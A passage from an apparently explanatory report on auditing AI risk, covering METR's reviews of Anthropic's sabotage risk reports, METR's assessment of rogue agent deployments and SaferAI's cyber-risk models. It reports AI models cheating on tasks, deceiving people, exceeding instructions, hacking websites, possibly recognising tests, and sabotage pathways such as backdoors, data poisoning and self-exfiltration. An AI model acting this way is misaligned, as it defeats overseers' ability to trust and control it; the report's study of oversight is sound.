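With so few failure records, AI teams' judgements would probably differ at least as much. The teams would also lack an agreed way to turn test results into estimates of risk. Touzet and colleagues list a validated link between laboratory evaluations and real-world risk among the research still to be done. Without that link, two teams can see the same score on a hacking test and reasonably choose very different probabilities of a successful attack on a hospital.

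A useful experiment would give perhaps eight teams the same AI system, test results, safeguards and release plans. Each team would first write its own scenarios and estimate the risk independently. The organisers would then fix the scenarios and the factual inputs, such as how many people will have access, and ask for new estimates. If the spread of estimates fell sharply, as it did for the discharge pipe, auditors could achieve a lot by checking facts and definitions. If it stayed large, a regulator would have little reason to certify that any one team's figure was below a limit.

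At least two teams should use each method, and one team should use two methods. The plan for an earlier European ammonia exercise included a similar check, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The Dutch environment ministry was to run the same software as another team, so that the organisers could separate differences between teams from differences between a quick and a detailed analysis.

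The experiment also needs data to compare the estimates with. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* stresses the value of comparing methods with data instead of only with each other. Organisers can't wait for an AI catastrophe to test the estimates, but they could ask the teams to predict smaller events along the way to one, such as how often human testers will get past a particular safeguard or how often a monitoring system will miss a planted attack. The teams would make these predictions before anyone runs the trials.

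To test whether the teams make mistakes independently, the organisers could hide a known weakness in the evidence, such as two monitoring systems that both stop working when one server fails. If each team had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing it, all eight would miss it in about one in 15,000 experiments. If all eight did miss it in a single experiment, that would be strong evidence that the weakness was harder to spot than the organisers had thought, or that the teams shared a blind spot. The organisers would need to hide several weaknesses of different kinds to tell which.

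## What reviews of AI developers' risk reports have found

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published several assessments of its own risks, and the non-profit METR has reviewed three of them. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time but also found gaps in the reasoning. By the third review, it thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support the conclusion.

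### Anthropic's pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a rehearsal. Anthropic's policy at the time required a full written argument about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what the developer intended, once its models passed a certain level of capability. None had passed it yet, but the report makes such an argument, mainly about Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because it described how much risk existed, whereas "safety case" might have implied that the risk met a level fixed in advance.

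The risk in question was sabotage, in which an AI model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The table lists the nine pathways Anthropic considered and shows whether METR agreed, in its first two reviews, that each added little to the expected risk.

| What the AI model might do | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose, across the board | Agree | Mostly agree |
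| Sabotage particular safety research projects | Agree | Agree |
| Hide backdoors in code for later AI models to use | Agree | Agree |
| Poison the training data of later AI models | Agree | Mostly agree |
| Leak information to harm its developer | Agree | Not in the report |
| Copy itself out of the company and operate independently | Agree | Agree |
| Keep running inside the company without permission | Agree | Agree |
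| Sabotage research at other large AI developers | Agree | Agree |
| Distort decisions in major governments | Agree | Mostly agree |

For each pathway in this risk model, Anthropic listed the factors that reduce the risk and judged how strong each one was. A nuclear PRA instead multiplies probabilities through event trees. Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

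Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour, experience with Claude in ordinary use and the model's similarity to earlier versions. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors looked for a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible.

The three claims depend on one another. If Opus 4 could hide its reasoning, it might also be able to hide its abilities in a test and its goals in an audit, so the evidence for the other two claims would be much weaker.

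### The reviews of October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. For example, it asked whether anyone had trained the model to conceal an ability, and whether there was any reason to think its written reasoning was misleading.

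Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. Such pressure matters because an AI model that is penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It could interview only one, who gave no substantially different account. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier AI models. Much of the review therefore depended on Anthropic answering honestly.

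The final version of METR's review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. One significant issue was that Opus 4 might have learned to avoid mentioning a bad goal without ever reasoning about it in writing. Another was that it might recognise a test without saying so in writing, which would make its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

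METR was also unimpressed that auditors had found the deliberately trained faults in trials. Those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that auditors would find subtle or rare ones. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited.

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a separate review. According to Anthropic (2025), this team and METR saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the redactions. Bowman and colleagues report that both reviews endorsed the estimated level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. The two endorsements aren't fully independent, because METR had read a draft of the internal review while preparing its own. The correction about training pressure is a better argument for having an outside reviewer, because people inside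 Anthropic could have established the facts at any time, but the company did so only after METR asked.

### The review of March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable AI model that was already publicly available. METR received the unredacted text and a draft of another internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains two main objections, one about the model's goals and the other about its abilities.

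Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR said it was "uncertain" about this claim, because the model might recognise that the test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic replied in the report that it generated fresh scenarios for each run, but a fresh scenario can still look like a test. METR had also seen bad behaviour that the tests had missed. It found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous version, although it had used different equipment and checks for the two.

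To assess Opus 4.6's capabilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new capability. It wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail at, so that others could test the prediction.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's questions and raised others. Anthropic disclosed that one test of the model's ability to do hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This information, which was not in the public report, made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

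Anthropic revised the report in early March, which allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The staff survey and the review of May 2026

METR's third review covered one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February edition of a series about all the company's AI models. In this section, Anthropic considered what would happen if an AI model could do research and development by itself in fields where very fast progress is dangerous, such as weapons or AI. It argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research and AI research would probably be among the first fields to be automated.

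Anthropic's usual tests could no longer support the first step, because recent AI models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that ruling out this capability now required more subjective assessments than it would like. The main evidence was the same survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to its tools.

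METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. Anthropic therefore could not conclude from those answers that the risk was very low, however many employees it asked.

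Anthropic named the capability level in the survey's heading and told staff in the introduction that it would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged staff towards the reassuring answer. It also doubted that they could judge this well even with neutral wording, because it had found in its own earlier trials that it is hard to get accurate answers about how AI affects people's work.

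Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with only those five, and four of them changed their answer to "Unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". The company then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It should have reported that fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR had no evidence that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, questioning only the worrying answers tends to reduce their number.

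METR also found gaps in the argument around the survey. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic hadn't argued for this or compared the fields. An AI model could also speed up AI research dramatically without replacing everyone. If it did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

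In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that METR "would likely disagree" with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

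### Auditing an argument and answering the question

METR's ratings for the main steps of the case show how it could reject the argument and accept the conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
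| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation by Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR was uncertain about the second claim, which connects the first to the third, so it can't have agreed with the third because of Anthropic's argument. It audited that argument and found it inadequate, then used additional evidence to answer the question about the risk itself.

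The same could happen at the imaginary plant with two safeguards. If the operator multiplies the failure rates of A and B without giving a reason to treat them as independent, an auditor should reject the calculation. But if the auditor has seen two separate power supplies at the plant, they may still believe that the answer of 0.00005 accidents a year is about right.

The right next step depends on which of the two verdicts the decision-maker needs. A regulator that requires a sound safety case would send Anthropic's section back, as the British inspector did with the UK ABWR's PSA, without having to decide how dangerous the system was. A regulator that only wants to know whether the danger is low could accept METR's answer and let the company continue. The company would then benefit from evidence it hadn't produced and have less reason to improve its own analysis before the next AI model.

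METR's answer also got less scrutiny than Anthropic's. METR examined Anthropic's survey line by line, but explained its own grounds for calling the risk very low only briefly and attached no probability to it. Some of those grounds are open to question, because the public might hear nothing if an AI model were speeding up research inside its developer without fully automating it, the possibility METR accused Anthropic of missing. METR did see some of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and found it meaningful but insufficient without the outside evidence. An outsider who makes their own assessment of the risk has in effect produced a small risk model, which somebody else should be able to audit too. METR has since made a fuller assessment of this kind with several developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

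### What Anthropic changed

After the pilot, Anthropic substantially revised its list of threats and changed its training to make its models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues say that both the internal team and METR contributed to these changes. The May review had smaller effects. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed these corrections, and advised readers to use the first. Neither correction fixes the survey, so METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1 per cent", along with other evidence such as trends in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms.

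Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also requires external review of a risk report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" AI model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusion. An AI model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

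A weakness of this trigger is that Anthropic decides whether an AI model is highly capable, which is the kind of decision METR criticized in May. If another badly designed survey led the company to conclude that a model was below the threshold, the rule wouldn't require an outsider to look at the survey.

Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. The reviewer needs relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and reasons to be candid. It must assess the information, reasoning and redactions, list its disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It may publish anything that isn't confidential. These terms are better than those METR had in early 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication altogether.

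For now, however, the formal external review can arrive after Anthropic has decided whether its risk report is adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make that decision and approve the report. The company then sends the report to the board and the Trust, gives it to the external reviewer within a week of doing so, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic usually seeks informal outside feedback earlier, and it hopes eventually to complete the full review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

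The policy also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That check excludes substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the company published a report on time without noticing that a survey in it was worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which covers the February 2026 version of the policy, calls the risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

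### Would a reviewer say no?

Sceptics can object that METR's agreement was easy to give and does not show that it would disagree with a developer about a more dangerous model. All three reviews concerned AI models that few people thought could cause a catastrophe on their own.

A small calculation supports them. Suppose one reviewer approves every report, while a careful one approves 95 per cent of reports on systems whose risk really is low. The careful reviewer would approve three such reports in a row about 86 per cent of the time, so three approvals barely help to tell the two reviewers apart.

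The criticisms are more informative than the approvals. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have said publicly that the company's evidence was inadequate, or explained how the company had miscounted its own employees. Anthropic could have vetoed the March and May reviews but didn't. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one never appeared. The published criticisms are reasonable evidence that METR will criticise an argument in public, but they don't show what either side would do if METR rejected a conclusion.

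None of the reviews could have delayed a launch, because the AI models were already public when METR finished. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It did not give that rating to any of Anthropic's claims in the three final reviews. In May it explained that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

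Reviewers won't always have that outside evidence. In October 2025, METR could cite Opus 4's limited abilities. By 2026 it was relying partly on weeks and then months of public use, which isn't available before a release. If METR had reviewed the automated research section before Opus 4.6 came out, it would have had the survey, some internal material and its own tests, but no record of public use.

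Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an internal system called "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than the company's best public AI model and which it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The case for an outside review was therefore stronger than in the spring, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust had not requested one.

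*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that laws in California and New York and a European code of practice call for risk reports on models that developers use internally. An outsider reviewing those reports would have to rely much more on what the developer chose to measure.

Readers without special access can also find weaknesses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), goes through the August report claim by claim. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably expose a seriously misaligned AI model. thezvi replied that during an evaluation, the company's AI models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a search through old records. These incidents support METR's advice from October 2025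 that Anthropic should put more work into finding and recording incidents before using their absence as evidence, though they don't show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6.

According to thezvi, Anthropic also acknowledges in the August report that several of its claims would fail if its AI models were good at acting covertly. A reviewer could concentrate on the claim that they are not, and could state before seeing the results which findings would make it reject the conclusion. If the review took place before a release and Anthropic had agreed to wait for it, the public would learn much more from an approval than from the three METR has given so far.

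## Risk assessments of AI developers made by outsiders

An outsider can also set the developer's argument aside and assess the risk from scratch. METR did this in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It saw a great deal of private information but stated its main conclusion in words rather than numbers. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has used public data and expert judgement to build something closer to a nuclear risk model, with scenarios, probabilities and damage in dollars. A regulator that wanted to replace a developer's risk model would need both private information and numerical estimates.

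### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR assessed the AI agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whole companies so that it could repeat the exercise periodically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one AI model at its public release.

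METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. The three aren't independent, though, because an agent that becomes more capable may also get better at evading safeguards.

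Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal AI models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR added results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

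On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

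METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

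Before publishing, METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The companies could redact or anonymise their own information, but they had no right to approve the public report. They could also withdraw without the public finding out, until they approved any information for disclosure. METR said it had found no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

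METR put the same questions to four companies in the same month, which is the main attraction for a regulator. The American nuclear regulator's SPAR models offer a similar advantage, but they also let the regulator compare one plant with another. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers of the public report can't easily tell whose agents or safeguards were the most worrying.

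METR's main conclusion also covers only part of what Kaplan and Garrick asked of a risk estimate. It describes what can go wrong, but it indicates the likelihood only with the word "plausibly", which one reader may take to mean 5 per cent and another 50 per cent. It also doesn't quantify the harm that might follow a rogue deployment. The report is therefore a good reason to question a developer's low estimate of the risk, but a regulator couldn't replace that estimate with the report's conclusion and compare it with a numerical limit.

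### From a ransomware attack to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's general method. The same team applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), defining each scenario by its attacker, its target and the route between them. In the scenario they worked out most fully, ten-person criminal groups use a flaw in internet-facing software to break into companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The groups steal each company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

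The team first estimated the yearly damage without any significant help from AI:

| Factor | Best estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making such attacks | 10 | Counts of ransomware users, narrowed by skill, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Working capacity and past cases |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.064 | The chances of the separate steps, multiplied |
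| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | Surveys of ransom payments and recovery costs |

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The attack has a low chance of success, even though most of its steps are likely to work, because one failure stops it. The attackers have to get in, run their software, gain wider access, move through the network, copy the data out and encrypt the files. Murray and colleagues estimate each step's chance of working assuming the previous one worked, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

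The team published its working, so a reader can audit it. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three estimates: 150 from the hours a group could work, 350 from past cases, and 400 from how often a group would need to succeed to stay motivated. The 350 comes from dividing about 35 successful attacks per group per year by a 10 per cent success rate. But 200 attempts at the final success rate of 6.4 per cent give only about 13 successes. With 35 successes, the yearly damage would be about $280 million.

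The team's own cross-check supports the lower figure. Scaled up to all ransomware groups, 13 successes a year would mean roughly $600 million in ransoms, not far from the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. With 35 successes, the total would be about $1.6 billion, twice that amount. A reviewer could still dispute the estimate, but it is a specific number with known sources.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts then imagined attackers with an AI model that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty, and estimated each factor again. They gave a best guess, a range from the lowest to the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They could revise their answers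 after an online discussion.

Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part, and the ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different specialists. The team tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, and Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower, by up to 70 per cent. The increases in total risk calculated from Claude's estimates and from the experts' sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. It is also awkward for an outside assessor to depend on a product of a company it may have to assess.

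Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across all the experts. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of results instead of a single figure. With Claude's estimates and the AI capabilities of October 2025, the yearly damage from the ransomware scenario ranged from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much.

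In seven of the nine scenarios, AI increased the expected damage. It appeared to reduce the damage from espionage by states and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. This cut off some of the very high values and lowered the average, which accounts for part of the apparent drop.

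Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They think the results are more useful for comparing scenarios and deciding which defences to strengthen first. The two benchmarks are a particular weakness because they leave some steps uncovered. For example, the risk model predicts the outcome of ransom negotiations partly from how well an AI model solves cryptography puzzles. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about the work, a team member called the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and said that richer evidence would follow.

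Other outsiders have tried similar methods. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* converts a cyber capability into expected yearly damage. The experts' median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, but the group was small and disagreed about which safeguards would help most. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, uses test results to inform Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link separate events or quantities by probability. SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks.

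A larger problem with replacing a developer's risk model with SaferAI's is that only the benchmark score in SaferAI's calculation differs between developers. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous capabilities, because determined people could get around the safeguards on the most advanced models. Two developers with the same scores would therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one blocked nearly all misuse and the other blocked none. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that attackers get access, but much of the evidence for that factor is in the developer's own records.

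### A disagreement about the middle term

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a simpler calculation that makes room for safeguards:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given capability) × P(harm given misuse)

Suppose a developer and an outsider both estimate the chance that criminals will use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers in the coming year. They agree on a 50 per cent chance that the model is capable enough and a 10 per cent chance that an attack using it would succeed. But the developer trusts its safeguards and puts the chance of misuse at 2 per cent, while the outsider has seen people get around similar safeguards and puts it at 20 per cent.

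| Input | Developer | Outsider | What only the developer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unreleased AI models and versions without safeguards |
| Misuse given capability | 0.02 | 0.2 | Records of blocked requests, closed accounts and monitoring |
| Harm given misuse | 0.1 | 0.1 | Very little, since the evidence comes from hospitals, police and security firms |
| Harm in the coming year | 0.001 | 0.01 | |

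The developer's estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the outsider's is 1 in 100. If the regulator's limit were 1 in 500, the developer would pass by a factor of two on its own estimate and fail by a factor of five on the outsider's. The whole gap comes from the input the outsider knows least about.

The developer could still be wrong. Its 2 per cent may come from a trial in which testers got past the safeguards in 2 of 100 attempts, but the formula needs the chance that anyone misuses the AI model during the year. If ten groups each try once, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent, close to the outsider's figure. The two sides could be using the same evidence to estimate different probabilities. To settle the disagreement, the outsider needs to know how many groups have tried, and the developer has the best record of that.

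An outsider who receives the developer's records can build a better risk model, but the model will be less independent. If the developer's monitoring misses half the attackers, both the developer and the outsider will underestimate how many there are.

The regulator can also work backwards from its limit. With the other two inputs fixed, the chance of misuse has to be below 0.002 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1), or 4 per cent. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the chance is below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on an exact one. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the general relationship in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Once someone has set the acceptable risk and measured the capability, the risk model determines how strong the safeguards must be. They think regulators should set the acceptable risk through a democratic process, as in aviation, instead of leaving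 it to each developer.

### What a capability test contributes

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, for example in hacking. These capability evaluations can therefore supply an input to a risk model but can't replace one. If the institute showed that the AI model in the example could carry out the whole attack in a realistic simulation, both sides should raise the first input from 0.5 to nearly 1. The developer's result would double to 1 in 500, which is the limit, and the outsider's to 1 in 50. The results would still differ by a factor of ten, because the test doesn't measure how many criminals will get past the safeguards.

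In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind uses capability evaluations to determine whether an AI model needs safeguards. It uses red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, to determine whether they are good enough. Red teaming bears on the middle term, but neither test predicts how well a hospital would withstand an attack.

A government test replaces one of the developer's claims with a measurement that the developer didn't make. An outside modeller can use that measurement without accepting the rest of the developer's argument.

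### What nuclear modellers have

Nuclear risk models also produce estimates that nobody can confirm by observation, and the simulator trials at Halden showed how badly analysts can misjudge human error. But nuclear modellers know far more about their inputs than AI risk modellers do. Engineers can test a pump hundreds of times and count the failures. Murray and colleagues found little comparable data for their baseline, because criminals rarely publicise failed attacks and victims may hide successful ones. There is even less data on harm traceable to AI. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the baseline.

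AI models also lack separate parts whose failure rates an analyst could combine. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may develop ways of failing that nobody has listed. They therefore recommend bands that each span orders of magnitude. In the hospital example, the two results would be roughly one band apart.

Nuclear reviewers share a published standard for what a good PRA contains. Campos and colleagues suggest that AI developers could draw on general risk management standards, but outside assessors don't yet agree even on how to express risk. METR describes it in words, SaferAI in dollars per year, and Wisakanto and colleagues in bands of likelihood and severity. If two of these assessments disagree, a regulator first has to work out whether they are about the same thing.

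AI systems also change much faster than reactors. A SPAR model could go six to eight years without a significant update, whereas METR expected its conclusion to weaken within months. SaferAI's approach partly addresses this by letting a reviewer enter a new benchmark score without questioning the experts again. But once AI models can solve every task in the benchmarks, a more capable model gets the same score and the same estimated risk. Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, so a risk model that requires both steps would leave out many of its attacks.

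Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested, as METR had warned in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. Tests can also err in the opposite direction by overstating a model's capabilities, since agents sometimes passed METR's tests by cheating. Repeating a test many times makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove either error.

### Data from the incidents of 2026

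Supporters of outside risk models can reply that the lack of data is becoming less serious. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. These incidents, like the accident precursors that the American nuclear regulator counts, can show how often the early steps towards an accident occur, even if the accident itself never has.

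A modeller can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without also knowing how many times nothing went wrong. Anthropic's August report comes closer to providing a rate because, by thezvi's account, it gives both the three hacking incidents and the 141,006 occasions of unintended internet access, or about one incident for every 47,000 occasions. Only the developer could have counted those occasions. An outsider could use the rate as a starting point for similar tests, but not for ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards are different.

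Incidents can also help a regulator choose between two risk models. Suppose the regulator initially thinks the developer's estimate of a 2 per cent chance of misuse in a year and the outsider's estimate of 20 per cent are equally likely to be right. If somebody misuses the AI model during the year, the probability that the outsider was right rises to 91 per cent. If nobody does, the probability that the developer was right rises only to 55 per cent, because a year without misuse was likely on either estimate. Three such years would raise it to about 65 per cent, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the AI model. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the misuse, and Anthropic found its three incidents only when it searched its old records.

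## What outsiders may see, who pays them and whether they are independent

Much of the evidence about an AI developer's risks is in the developer's own records, which outsiders can usually see only on terms the developer accepts. The terms cover what outsiders may read, whom they may question, how long they have, what they may publish and who pays them. Any of these terms can change the result of a review, even if everyone involved is honest.

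Who chooses the reviewer can change the result. Suppose the true risk at the imaginary plant is 0.0002 accidents a year, twice the limit, and any competent consultant has a 20 per cent chance of underestimating it by enough to pass the plant. If the regulator picks one consultant, the plant has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the operator can get preliminary opinions from five consultants and hire the one with the lowest figure, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. This assumes that the consultants' errors are independent, so the operator would gain less by choosing among five who all use the same failure database. But competent teams can disagree a great deal, as they did about the European ammonia store.

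*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop AI developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and best practice elsewhere. They would need confidential information for both tasks.

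### How much an auditor takes on trust

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

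At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. An AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, so Brundage and colleagues want developers, auditors and governments to start with pilots.

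METR's first review of Anthropic depended largely on the company's own answers. An auditor who relies on such answers can find an honest mistake, as METR did, but would struggle to detect a lie. To rule one out, the auditor would have to know that the records were complete, which the company itself may not know.

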